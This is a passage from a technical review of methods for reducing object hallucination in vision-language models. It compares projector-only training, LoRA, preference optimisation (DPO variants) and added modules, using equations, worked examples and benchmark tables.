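Liu, Lin and colleagues attribute mPLUG-Owl's higher final scores to LoRA. But mPLUG-Owl already led MiniGPT-4 by 351 points on perception before this training, and MiniGPT-4 gained almost as much by training only its projector matrix (280 points, against 331 for mPLUG-Owl). mPLUG-Owl's advantage is clearer when the correct answer is "no", where its accuracy rose by 23 points and MiniGPT-4's by 14. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to which weights were trained, but training the projector matrix alone clearly achieved a large part of the improvement.

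The retrained mPLUG-Owl also improved on POPE, from 52% to 86% accuracy on random questions but only from 60% to 65% on adversarial ones. Oddly, the original model scored higher on the adversarial questions, which are normally harder. The smaller gain probably better shows how the training affects hallucination of objects that a scene suggests but does not contain.

*Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces ReCaption, a method that needs far less data. ChatGPT extracts the nouns, verbs and adjectives from a caption, then writes five new captions that contain them. This produces 2,500 image-caption pairs from 500 images, and the model makes 20 training passes over them. On POPE's popular questions, F1 rose from 66.7 to 70.9 for the first LLaVA and from 41.3 to 48.6 for MiniGPT-4.

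ChatGPT does the rewriting from the text alone, so it may add details that aren't in the photograph. The retrained LLaVA also kept most of its tendency to answer "yes", with a recall of 92.8% and a precision of 57.3%. The original had answered "yes" every time, so even a slight reduction in that tendency would raise the score.

### Preference optimisation

Instruction tuning trains the model only on good answers. Preference optimisation adds a bad answer to the same question, so training can directly discourage a specific hallucination.

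Sun and colleagues' LLaVA-RLHF was the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to reduce hallucination. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the vision-language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues instead had people correct the hallucinated parts of about 1,400 answers, so that each original answer and its correction differ mainly in those parts. A successor, RLAIF-V, replaces the human judgments with those of openly available AI models.

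Many later methods use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a scoring model nor reinforcement learning. For an image and question x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here π is the probability the model gives to the whole answer, and π_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. With LoRA, the software can switch off the added matrices to get π_ref, so it doesn't have to store a second copy of the model.

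### A worked preference pair

Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) introduced CHAIR-DPO in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*. The method builds preference pairs without people or GPT-4. The model answers the same question twice, and an object detector lists the objects it detects in the image. The answer with the lower CHAIRi becomes the preferred one.

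In one of their examples, the question is what a soccer player is doing with the ball. In one answer he passes it to a teammate, and in the other he sends it toward a bench where the coach is sitting. Suppose the detector finds a ball but no bench, and "ball" and "bench" are the only words in the answers that match its list. CHAIRi is then 0/1 = 0% for the teammate answer and 1/2 = 50% for the bench answer, so the teammate answer becomes y_w and the bench answer becomes y_l.

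Before training, the model and its frozen copy give identical probabilities. Both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose training then makes the teammate answer 1.5 times as likely as it was and the bench answer half as likely. The ratio between the two probabilities has tripled. With β = 0.2, the loss is

−log σ(0.2 × log 3) = 0.59.

To lower the loss to about 0.11, where σ reaches 0.9, the ratio has to grow by a factor of 9^(1/β), which is 81 for β = 0.5 and about 59,000 for β = 0.2. A smaller β therefore moves the model further from its starting point. Spread over ten words, though, the factor of 59,000 is only a factor of three per word.

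The loss depends only on the ratio between the answers' probabilities, so training can also reduce it by making both answers less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls further. The loss also doesn't determine which weights to train. The gradient with respect to the visual tokens can be used to update the projector so that "bench" becomes less likely, just as the gradient inside the language model can be used to update LoRA.

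### How the pairs affect the result

A model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can learn the wrong thing if the answers differ in more than accuracy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Beyond Hallucinations* while developing HA-DPO. They asked a model to describe images from Visual Genome, which has detailed annotations, and had GPT-4 correct the hallucinations. As a result, the preferred answers were in GPT-4's style and the rejected ones in the model's own. During training, the model's sentences became less fluent until it repeated single words. This stopped when GPT-4 rewrote both answers in the same style.

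The gradient of the loss explains why style can dominate. It contains the difference

∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x),

multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model learns the preference. If the two answers differ in most of their words, most of this difference concerns style and little of it concerns the hallucinated object. CHAIR-DPO avoids the problem by sampling both answers from the model that it trains.

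HA-DPO raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE from 51.1% to 86.1%. The starting score is close to chance, and the training data included questions with correct and incorrect answers. Much of the gain could come from learning to answer such questions at all. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which already answered them well, offers a more demanding test. Compagnoni and colleagues compare several methods for this model on AMBER's descriptions:

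| Method for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| HA-DPO | 30.9% | 49.8% |
| mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% |
| MFPO | 22.5% | 55.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 14.7% | 46.6% |
| REVERSE | 10.2% | 26.9% |

All the methods except REVERSE are forms of DPO. REVERSE has the lowest hallucination rate but loses almost half of the original coverage. CHAIR-DPO with β = 0.2 more than halves the hallucination rate and loses only about a tenth of the coverage, so shorter or vaguer descriptions are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. MFPO, a DPO variant with an additional loss that compares images, reduces hallucination and raises coverage, which shows that preference training doesn't always reduce coverage.

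Individual descriptions show the loss of coverage. For a picture of a red sports car, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned a stop sign, a few other cars and a person. Compagnoni and colleagues mark the other cars and the person as hallucinations, but not the stop sign. After CHAIR-DPO, the description mentions none of the three.

CHAIR-DPO's results on COCO images probably overstate how well it reduces hallucination in general, because its detector uses COCO's categories and its training rewards a low CHAIRi, the metric used in the test. The share of COCO captions with a hallucinated object fell by 72%, from 50.6% to 14.4%. On AMBER, which covers many more kinds of object, the corresponding share fell by 58%, which is still a large drop.

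Choosing which pairs to train on also contributed. Compagnoni and colleagues discarded the nearly 90% of pairs whose two answers had the same CHAIRi and kept 70,000 others. Compared with training on all the pairs at β = 0.2, this lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER from 17.2% to 14.7% and coverage from 48.4% to 46.6%. The effect on other abilities depended on the base model. LLaVA-1.5-7B's perception score on MME rose from 1,474 to 1,519, while that of LLaVA-MORE-8B, a newer model with the same design, fell from 1,532 to 1,413.

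Methods from 2026 still place their trainable weights in the language model. *P²-DPO* (2026) uses LoRA at rank 64 in the attention modules. *Context Blindness in DPO*, by Ko and colleagues (2026), describes training LoRA at rank 128 in the language model's linear layers on four RTX 4090 graphics cards. If LoRA covers every such layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, it adds about 320 million trainable weights, 15 times as many as the projector has. Any advantage over projector training could therefore come from the number of trainable weights as well as their position.

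### Preference training with the middle layers frozen

One early preference method left nearly all of the language model frozen. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) had annotators mark the accurate and inaccurate parts of 16,000 image descriptions by InstructBLIP. They then trained only InstructBLIP's Q-Former and output layer, keeping all the attention and feed-forward modules between the two frozen.

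Their version of DPO doesn't need pairs of answers. For each marked passage y, with x now standing for the image, the question and the text before the passage, it computes

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The loss is −log σ(βr) for an accurate passage and −log σ(−βr) for an inaccurate one. In the soccer example, training with this loss would lower the probability of "toward a bench where the coach is sitting" without penalizing the accurate words before it.

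Human annotators rated 71% of the model's content as accurate before training and 83% after. The inaccurate share fell from 29% to 17%, a reduction of 41%. Another approach, in which the original model writes 16 descriptions and a scoring model picks the best, reached 82%. Training achieved about the same accuracy without generating 16 descriptions for every question.

The result depended on how the loss treated interpretive passages, such as remarks on the mood of a scene. When Gunjal and colleagues counted them as bad, accuracy was 70%, slightly below the original model's. They suspect that InstructBLIP tends to end its descriptions with such a remark, so making the remark less likely leads the model to keep writing, and it soon runs out of real objects to describe.

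These figures come from only 50 images. Gunjal and colleagues also noticed that the descriptions had become somewhat more generic, though they did not measure coverage. Their experiment shows that preference training can reduce hallucination considerably without changing any attention heads in the language model. But because they trained the output layer as well as the Q-Former, we can't tell what training the Q-Former alone would have achieved.

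### Which weights each method trains

| Method and base model | Trained weights | Data | Hardware | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRV-Instruction, MiniGPT-4-7B (Liu, Lin and colleagues) | one projector matrix | 400,000 instructions | Quadro RTX 8000 | MME accuracy when "no" is correct: 54% → 68% |
| LRV-Instruction, mPLUG-Owl-7B (Liu, Lin and colleagues) | LoRA in the language model | LRV-Instruction in place of LLaVA's data | Quadro RTX 8000 | same measure: 55% → 78% |
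| ReCaption, LLaVA (Wang, He and colleagues) | not specified | 2,500 rewritten captions | not specified | POPE F1, popular: 66.7 → 70.9 |
| HA-DPO, MiniGPT-4 (Zhao and colleagues) | LoRA | 2,000 images, three rewrites each | 8 A100 GPUs, under an hour | POPE accuracy: 51.1% → 86.1% |
| CHAIR-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B (Compagnoni and colleagues) | LoRA, rank 128 | 70,000 answer pairs | 16 A100 GPUs | AMBER hallucination rate: 35.0% → 14.7% |
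| Fine-grained DPO, InstructBLIP (Gunjal and colleagues) | Q-Former and output layer | 12,800 annotated descriptions | not specified | accurate content: 71% → 83% |

None of these methods updates every weight of the language model, except possibly ReCaption. The results don't show which weights are best to train, because the methods also differ in base model, data and evaluation measure.

### Training different parts on the same data

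A fairer comparison trains different parts of one model on the same examples. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with LLaVA-1.5-13B in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, VHTest, has 1,200 questions about generated images and covers eight kinds of error, including shape, color, position and counting. They trained on 960 of the questions and tested on the other 240.

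They tried training different combinations of the image encoder, the projector and the language model, and compared the results on MME and on yes/no versions of the test questions. Training all three parts gave the best overall results and took 18 minutes on a single A6000 GPU. By the usual accounting, full fine-tuning of 13 billion weights needs about 208 GB, and an A6000 has 48 GB, so the training must have used LoRA or kept much of its data in main memory.

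| Test | Before | After training all three parts |
|---|---|---|
| VHTest, open questions | 22.9% | 29.6% |
| VHTest, yes/no questions | 55.7% | 58.8% |
| POPE, average F1 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| MME, perception | 1,531 | 1,557 |
| MME, cognition | 295 | 288 |

The model answered 16 more of the 240 open questions correctly, and 11 of those 16 concern position or shape. On questions about whether an object exists, which are the closest to object hallucination, it got one more right out of 30, and one fewer right on the yes/no version. The average gain on yes/no questions was about three points, which could easily be chance. The score on POPE, which has far more questions, fell by 1.1 points.

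The way Huang and colleagues built the benchmark may also favor training the encoder. They started with pairs of photographs that CLIP encodes very similarly but another encoder, DINOv2, encodes differently. They then used GPT-4V to describe what made such images difficult, and generated new images from the descriptions. Errors that begin in CLIP are therefore probably more common in this benchmark than in ordinary photographs. The experiment is a reason to consider unfreezing the encoder for such images, but it is weak evidence that reducing object hallucination requires training the language model.

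### The recipes of current open models

Developers of general-purpose models freeze the language model only briefly, if at all. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, has four pretraining stages. The first trains only the projector, which learns to connect the frozen encoder and language model, and the other three train all the weights. InternVL3.5, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, trains the encoder, projector and language model together from the start of multimodal pretraining.

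These recipes have to train the model for many tasks, including reading documents, comparing several images and following long instructions, so they don't show that reducing hallucination alone requires so much training. They do give later methods a better starting point than the frozen Llama-2 in VILA. For example, Qwen3-VL's language model has already learned from a great many images before anyone freezes it and retrains the projector.

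## Training only the projector

Retraining the projector of a finished vision-language model can take less than an hour on one GPU. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 while keeping the image encoder and language model frozen. Their method, AdaVIB, reduced the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object from 47.8% to 18.4%, a relative drop of 62%. This is close to the 72% drop that CHAIR-DPO achieved on COCO captions by training LoRA adapters in the language model, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

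### Visual tokens that match too few words

AdaVIB starts from a comparison between visual tokens and word vectors. Bai and colleagues average an image's visual tokens into a single vector z̄ and take its dot product with the vector e_i of every word piece in the vocabulary. They then turn the results into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z̄ · e_i) / Σ_j exp(z̄ · e_j).

The entropy of this distribution, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how spread out it is. An even spread over k words has entropy log k, so e^H is roughly the number of words the image matches.

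Bai and colleagues regard very low entropy as overconfidence. They think the projector has learned accidental associations from its training data and so matches irrelevant features strongly with particular words. For the man on the couch, a dark patch on the armrest might push the visual tokens strongly toward "remote".

They examined hallucinated captions from a MiniGPT-4 whose projector they had tuned in the ordinary way. In most of these captions, the best-matching word had a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1. The average entropy was 0.64, equivalent to an even spread over about two words, compared with 1.30, or nearly four words, with AdaVIB. But they did not report these figures for captions without hallucinations, which might have equally high scores and low entropy.

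### A penalty on information

Ordinary projector training minimizes −log p(y | z, q), where z stands for the visual tokens, q for the question and y for the correct answer. AdaVIB adds random noise to the visual tokens during training:

z = μ(v) + σ(v) ⊙ ε.

Here v is a feature vector from the encoder, ε is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. μ is the existing projector, which starts from its pretrained weights. A new linear layer computes σ, the strength of the noise for each entry. In LLaVA-1.5, this layer adds about 4 million weights, for a total of 25.2 million trainable weights.

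The full loss is

L = −log p(y | z, q) + β · KL( p(z | v) ‖ r(z) ).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the noisy visual tokens for this image and a reference distribution r(z) that is the same for all images. If the two distributions were identical for every image, the penalty would be zero, but the visual tokens would carry no information about the image. The first term counteracts this because predicting the answer requires information about the image. Training should therefore preserve the features that improve predictions and let noise obscure the rest. This approach is called a variational information bottleneck, which is what "VIB" in the name stands for.

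Suppose the reference distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The penalty for one entry of the vector is then

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

For an entry with μ = 2, the penalty is 3.8 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and 2.0 when it has a standard deviation of 1. The extra noise lowers the penalty but makes the entry less informative.

The "Ada" stands for an adaptive rule that sets the weight of the penalty separately for each training example:

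β′ = −β log( H / log |V| ),

where |V| is the vocabulary size, 32,000 for Vicuna. An image whose visual tokens match only a few words gets a low H and therefore a larger penalty. The effect is modest at the entropies that Bai and colleagues report. The rule multiplies β by 2.8 when H is 0.64 and by 2.1 when H is 1.30, a difference of about a third. By comparison, they tried base values of β from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁹ and got the best results at 10⁻⁷.

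After training, the model uses μ(v) without noise, so AdaVIB adds no computation when the model answers questions.

### Results on captions

Bai and colleagues trained on 5,000 image-text pairs from LLaVA's instruction data in a single pass. On one A100 GPU, this took about 20 minutes for MiniGPT-4 and 40 minutes for LLaVA-1.5. They then had the models caption 5,000 other COCO images.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRi | MiniGPT-4, CHAIRs | MiniGPT-4, CHAIRi |
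|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 10.8% | 27.1% | 7.8% |
| Ordinary projector tuning | 26.7% | 7.2% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary tuning with dropout | 22.7% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |
| AdaVIB without the noise | 22.3% | 6.4% | 18.5% | 6.2% |
| AdaVIB with a fixed β | 19.2% | 5.7% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| AdaVIB | 18.4% | 5.5% | 16.2% | 5.2% |

Ordinary tuning accounts for 72% of the total drop in CHAIRs on both models. On LLaVA, it does about as well as LURE, which trains a second model to correct finished captions and has a CHAIRs score of 27.1%. Standard dropout, which here sets a random 10% of the projector's outputs to zero during training, provides about half of AdaVIB's remaining advantage on LLaVA and about a quarter on MiniGPT-4. The adaptive rule contributes less than one point.

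These results don't fit well with overconfidence as the main cause of hallucination. During ordinary tuning, the entropy fell sharply, meaning the visual tokens matched fewer and fewer words, yet the tuned models hallucinated much less than the original ones. Overconfidence may still explain part of the gap between ordinary tuning and AdaVIB, but that gap is smaller than the improvement from ordinary tuning itself.

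### Shorter captions or better ones?

Bai and colleagues report neither the length of the captions nor their coverage, so the models may simply have mentioned fewer objects. The two CHAIR figures allow a rough estimate. If a caption mentions m objects and each is hallucinated independently with probability c, then

CHAIRs = 1 − (1 − c)^m.

Using CHAIRi as c, we estimate about 5.7 objects per caption for the unchanged LLaVA-1.5, 4.2 after ordinary tuning and 3.6 with AdaVIB. For MiniGPT-4, the estimates are 3.9, 3.2 and 3.3. The exact numbers are unreliable because hallucinations tend to cluster in the same captions, but LLaVA's captions probably did become less complete.

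Mentioning fewer objects would not by itself explain the whole improvement. At AdaVIB's error rate of 5.5% per object, captions with 5.7 objects would have a CHAIRs of only about 27%, compared with the original 47.8%. But the error rate per object tends to fall when captions get shorter, as it did when the first LLaVA was given a different instruction. A fair test would compare AdaVIB's captions with the original model's at the same length or coverage.

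### POPE scores after AdaVIB

POPE's yes/no questions avoid the problem of caption length. Bai and colleagues give these F1 scores:

| Model and training | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary tuning | 85.8 | 84.0 | 77.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, AdaVIB | 87.0 | 86.8 | 80.4 |
| MiniGPT-4, ordinary tuning | 80.8 | 72.9 | 71.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, AdaVIB | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.6 |

They don't give scores for the unchanged models. AdaVIB's random and popular scores are close to those of the unchanged LLaVA-1.5-7B in other tests, but its adversarial score is almost four points lower. Different prompts could explain this, but these figures are no evidence that projector training improved LLaVA's yes/no answers.

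Even the comparison with ordinary tuning is doubtful. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so recall can be calculated from accuracy and F1. Recall should be nearly the same in POPE's three settings because they differ only in their absent objects. For LLaVA with AdaVIB, recall is 90–92% in all three. For LLaVA with ordinary tuning, recall calculated from the published scores is 95% on random questions, 79% on popular ones and 82% on adversarial ones. At least one of the published scores is probably wrong or comes from a different run.

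By the same calculation, LLaVA with AdaVIB answered "yes" for about 34% of the absent objects in the adversarial setting. Its short answers therefore still often affirmed objects that weren't there, regardless of any change in its captions.

### Training the projector to match captions

AdaVIB makes the match between an image and individual words less sharp. Jing and colleagues found very low similarity between images and their whole captions, so they tried to strengthen that match with a contrastive loss. The loss has the same form as the one used to improve CLIP, but it compares the projected image with the language model's word vectors for the captions.

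The method has three versions. The first trains the projector in a 12-minute stage before LLaVA's usual two stages. The other two add the contrastive loss to the captioning loss in LLaVA's first stage, with a weight that starts at 5 and either stays fixed or changes during training. All three versions still train the language model afterward, during LLaVA's usual instruction tuning.

| Accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Separate stage | Added loss, fixed weight | Added loss, trained weight |
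|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE random | 87.4% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| POPE popular | 86.6% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| POPE adversarial | 85.1% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| Attributes | 64.7% | 64.3% | 63.8% | 61.0% |
| Relations | 67.6% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Knowledge: naming the entity | 78.4% | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| Knowledge: its relations | 56.8% | 59.4% | 59.2% | 59.2% |

With 3,000 questions per setting, a POPE accuracy near 87% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so most of the POPE changes could be due to chance. Jing and colleagues conclude that object hallucination may not depend directly on how well the projector matches images to text. The gains on knowledge questions are larger and appear in all three versions. Jing and colleagues suggest that a closer match helps the language model use its knowledge of a person or building, but they did not test this explanation.

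Their results look better on AMBER, where the separate stage raised the attribute score from 64 to 76. But the baseline scores of 83, 64 and 65 on existence, attributes and relations are the published 83.3, 64.6 and 65.6 with the decimals removed. If Jing and colleagues copied these scores instead of rerunning the model, differences in the test setup could explain much of the gain. All five models they trained, including those with a changed encoder or changed instruction data, gained at least 11 points on AMBER's attributes, but none gained more than about four points on the paper's own attribute questions.

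### How much first-stage training matters

The language model may adapt to whatever projector it gets, which would explain why changes to the first stage have so little effect on the finished model. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, trained projectors on different shares of LLaVA's 558,000 image-caption pairs. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning, which updated both the projector and the language model, and averaged its scores on 16 benchmarks. With MobileLLaMA, a language model with 1.4 billion weights, they obtained these averages:

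| Share of the image-caption pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% (random projector) | 30.9 |
| 10% | 37.1 |
| 20% | 37.7 |
| 40% | 38.3 |
| 100% | 38.2 |

The first 10% of the data provides 85% of the gain. A different collection of 1.2 million captions showed the same pattern.

Gröger and colleagues also averaged the weights of two projectors that started from the same weights but were trained on different captions. After instruction tuning, the model with the averaged projector did better than the models with either original. When they averaged two projectors that started from different random weights and were trained on the same captions, the CIDEr score for captions fell from about 80 to 0.7. They conclude that many different projectors work equally well, and that the first stage mainly moves visual tokens into a range that the language model can process.

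If so, a projector might not need captions at all. Their method PORTAL calculates one from two sets of statistics. It takes the encoder's features for 1,024 images and finds their mean μ_s, the 512 directions in which they vary most (the columns of V_s) and the spread σ_s along each direction. It does the same for the language model's word vectors, which gives μ_t, V_t and σ_t. The first layer of the projector is then

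W = V_t diag(σ_t / σ_s) V_sᵀ,  b = μ_t − Wμ_s.

The initialization maps the direction in which image features vary most to the direction in which word vectors vary most, the second to the second, and so on. If the spread along the first direction is 8 for images and 2 for words, a feature 4 units above the image mean ends up 1 unit above the word mean. The projector's second layer initially passes its input through unchanged. The calculation takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card, but it doesn't match images to words by meaning, such as a picture of a dog to the word "dog".

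After instruction tuning, models that started with PORTAL reached between 96.3% and 106.2% of the average score with normal first-stage training, across seven combinations of encoder and language model. Vicuna-7B with CLIP scored 47.4 with PORTAL and 48.0 with normal training. Gröger and colleagues estimated, from a curve between runs with 1,000 and 10,000 captions, that training the projector further on about 4,000 captions would close this gap. That takes about 135 times less computation than training on all 558,000. The saving applies only to the first stage, which took them less than four hours on eight A100 GPUs, and instruction tuning takes as much computation as before.

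They tested object hallucination on POPE as well:

| Language model and encoder | Normal first stage, F1 | Random projector, F1 | PORTAL, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, CLIP | 85.5 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CLIP | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CLIP | 85.7 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, SigLIP | 84.6 | 79.1 | 85.1 |

In all six combinations with CLIP, skipping the first stage changed F1 by at most half a point. More first-stage training is therefore unlikely to reduce object hallucination in a model whose language model is trained afterwards. With SigLIP, however, a random projector lowered F1 by more than five points, and PORTAL recovered those points without captions.

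Why PORTAL works is less clear. Language models normalize the length of each token before the attention step, so Gröger and colleagues argue that the spread of the tokens' directions is what counts. They measure it by ω, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens. If all tokens have the same length,

ω² = 1 / d_eff,  with d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the tokens and d_eff is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. It is 4.5 for CLIP's features and about 1,430 for Vicuna's word vectors. For tokens drawn from many images, PORTAL reduced ω from 0.23 to 0.10, compared with 0.06 for word vectors. Among the tokens of a single image, however, ω fell only from 0.25 to 0.24, and these are the tokens that the attention modules process together.

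PORTAL doesn't replace projector training for a frozen language model. Since it maps visual directions to word directions without regard to meaning, the language model must then learn what the visual tokens stand for. Every benchmark score above comes from a model whose projector and language model were both further trained in this way.

### What a projector can learn

A projector computes its output from the encoder's features alone, so training it can't add information about the image. It can only put the existing information into a form that the language model uses better. Comparing BLIP-2 with InstructBLIP shows how much this can matter. Both keep their language model frozen, but InstructBLIP trains BLIP-2's Q-Former further on instructions. Chandhok and colleagues tested both on common objects. Probes after the projector were right 99.0% of the time for BLIP-2 and 98.6% for InstructBLIP,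 while the models' written answers were right 38.0% and 70.0% of the time. The two may use different language models, which could account for part of the gain.

Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this with LLaVA-1.5 in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*. They used four sets of specialized images, covering 17 kinds of leaf disease, 47 textures, 23 skin diseases and 4 categories of disaster photographs. For each set, they trained only the projector in one copy of the model, and both the projector and the language model in another. They also trained a small classifier on the visual tokens to test how easily it could identify the categories from them. The scores are F1 averaged over the categories.

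| Images | Classifier on visual tokens: original → projector trained | LLaVA's answers: original | Projector trained | Projector and language model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | 57.0 → 41.3 | 10.6 | 22.2 | 59.8 |
| Textures | 64.0 → 47.4 | 18.8 | 45.1 | 74.5 |
| Skin diseases | 31.1 → 21.8 | 6.6 | 29.3 | 49.5 |
| Disaster photographs | 75.0 → 60.3 | 51.7 | 62.3 | 79.5 |

Projector training improved LLaVA's answers on all four sets, while the classifier got worse. Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model identifies the visual attributes even when frozen, and that the projector learns to make better use of the language model's existing abilities. Takishita and colleagues later found that the language model can largely make up for weak visual features, which supports this conclusion.

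The classifier's lower scores don't prove that the visual tokens lost information, though. After projector training, LLaVA's answers on skin diseases scored 29.3, while the classifier scored 21.8 on the same visual tokens, so the tokens must have contained information that the classifier missed. Projector training may have rearranged that information into a form that suits the language model but not the classifier.

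Training the projector alone achieved from 24% of the full gain (for leaf diseases) to 53% (for skin diseases). These figures probably understate how much it can reduce object hallucination. LLaVA had seen few diseased leaves before this training, but its language model had already learned from many pictures of dogs, cups and televisions, so a new projector may be enough to help it recognize common objects better. Fu and colleagues are less optimistic about tasks that depend on fine visual comparison, where they trace the bottleneck to the language model's ability to interpret visual representations.

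### Projector training compared with LoRA

None of these studies compares projector training with LoRA on the same data and also measures hallucination in the output. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, made such a comparison with 3D objects instead of photographs. Their encoder turns a cloud of 8,192 colored points into 513 feature vectors, and a three-layer projector passes these to the language model. For each model, they trained only the projector in one version and both the projector and rank-16 LoRA in the other. Every version had 16 hours on one A100 GPU.

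The models then described 3,000 objects in detail. A judge model received eight views of each object and counted the correct and incorrect details in the description. Precision is the share of correct details in this total. These are the averages with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge:

| Language model | Trained parts | Correct details | Incorrect details | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | projector | 5.61 | 2.17 | 72.1% |
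| Llama-3.1-8B | projector and LoRA | 6.09 | 2.35 | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | projector | 6.41 | 1.83 | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | projector and LoRA | 6.73 | 1.97 | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | projector | 6.58 | 1.95 | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | projector and LoRA | 6.83 | 2.02 | 77.2% |

The models in which only the projector was trained hallucinated slightly less, but they also gave fewer correct details, so precision was almost the same. The pattern held for all three language models when two other judge models were used. Counting only the incorrect details would have made projector training look better than it was.

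Projector training processed about twice as many examples as LoRA in the 16 hours, because LoRA is slower in practice even though the operation counts are almost the same. The two methods reached equal precision in that time, but LoRA did so with about half the examples.

Iskandar and colleagues also removed the LoRA weights from the jointly trained models and kept their projectors. For Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the number of incorrect details from 1.97 to 4.23, compared with 1.83 for the model trained with a frozen language model throughout. A projector is evidently fitted to the version of the language model it was trained with. A frozen language model therefore needs a projector trained against it, and a later update to the language model may require a new projector.

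Llama-3.1-8B had been trained only on text, yet it did well with a trained projector, unlike the frozen Llama-2 in VILA's experiment. This may be because Llama-3.1-8B had already learned to follow instructions. The test is also easier than describing photographs in one respect, because the language prior has less opportunity to cause errors when each example shows a single object, without a couch or a cup to suggest a remote that isn't there.

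## Adding small trainable modules to a frozen model

A retrained projector can only transform the information the image encoder supplies, and LLaVA's projector receives neither the question nor the answer so far. An added module can overcome the first limit by bringing in information from another network, such as an object detector, and the second by acting inside the frozen language model, where the question and the earlier words are available. The modules described here have between 82,000 and about 2 billion trainable weights.

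### PATCH: virtual tokens and a list of detected objects

Shang and colleagues' method, PATCH, gives the model 20 trainable virtual tokens and a written list of detected objects, with each object's name and bounding-box coordinates. For the photograph of the man on the couch, the input would consist of the visual tokens, the virtual tokens, the list and a question, such as whether there is a remote.

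Training changes only the 20 virtual tokens, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, for a total of 81,920 weights. The image encoder, projector, language model and detector stay frozen. The 20 vectors are the same for every image, but inside the language model they can take in information from the visual tokens before them. The list, the question and the answer come after the virtual tokens and can draw on them. Training can therefore change how the frozen model combines the image with the list.

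Shang and colleagues trained the virtual tokens on 3,000 adversarial POPE questions about A-OKVQA images and tested them on 3,000 adversarial questions about COCO images. Training took less than 20 minutes on one A100 GPU for LLaVA-1.5 and up to two hours for the other two models. They also tested the list without the tokens, which requires no training.

| Base model | Unchanged | List only, no training | List and trained virtual tokens |
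|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.2% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 57.7% | 70.7% | 88.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.3% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

For LLaVA-1.5, nearly all of the gain comes from the list. The trained tokens add about 0.3 points, or 8 more correct answers out of 3,000. For MiniGPT-v2, the list adds 5.4 points and the trained tokens add another 1.3.

For MiniGPT-4, by contrast, training helps more than the list does. Judging by its precision and recall, the unchanged model answered "yes" for about 82% of the absent objects. The list reduced this to 55%, and adding the trained tokens reduced it to 13%. Some of this improvement may come from learning how to answer POPE questions, since the training and test questions have the same form and balance of "yes" and "no". Training MiniGPT-4's virtual tokens without the list would show how much, but Shang and colleagues ran that test only on MiniGPT-v2.

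### What the virtual tokens contribute

The tests on MiniGPT-v2 vary the list and the tokens separately:

| Added to the image and question | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.4% |
| 20 trained tokens | 82.6% |
| 100 trained tokens | 77.7% |
| Names and positions | 88.8% |
| Names and positions, 20 trained tokens | 90.0% |
| Names and positions, 20 tokens trained from random values | 86.8% |
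| Names only, 20 trained tokens | 88.3% |
| Positions only | 80.7% |
| Positions only, 20 trained tokens | 88.7% |

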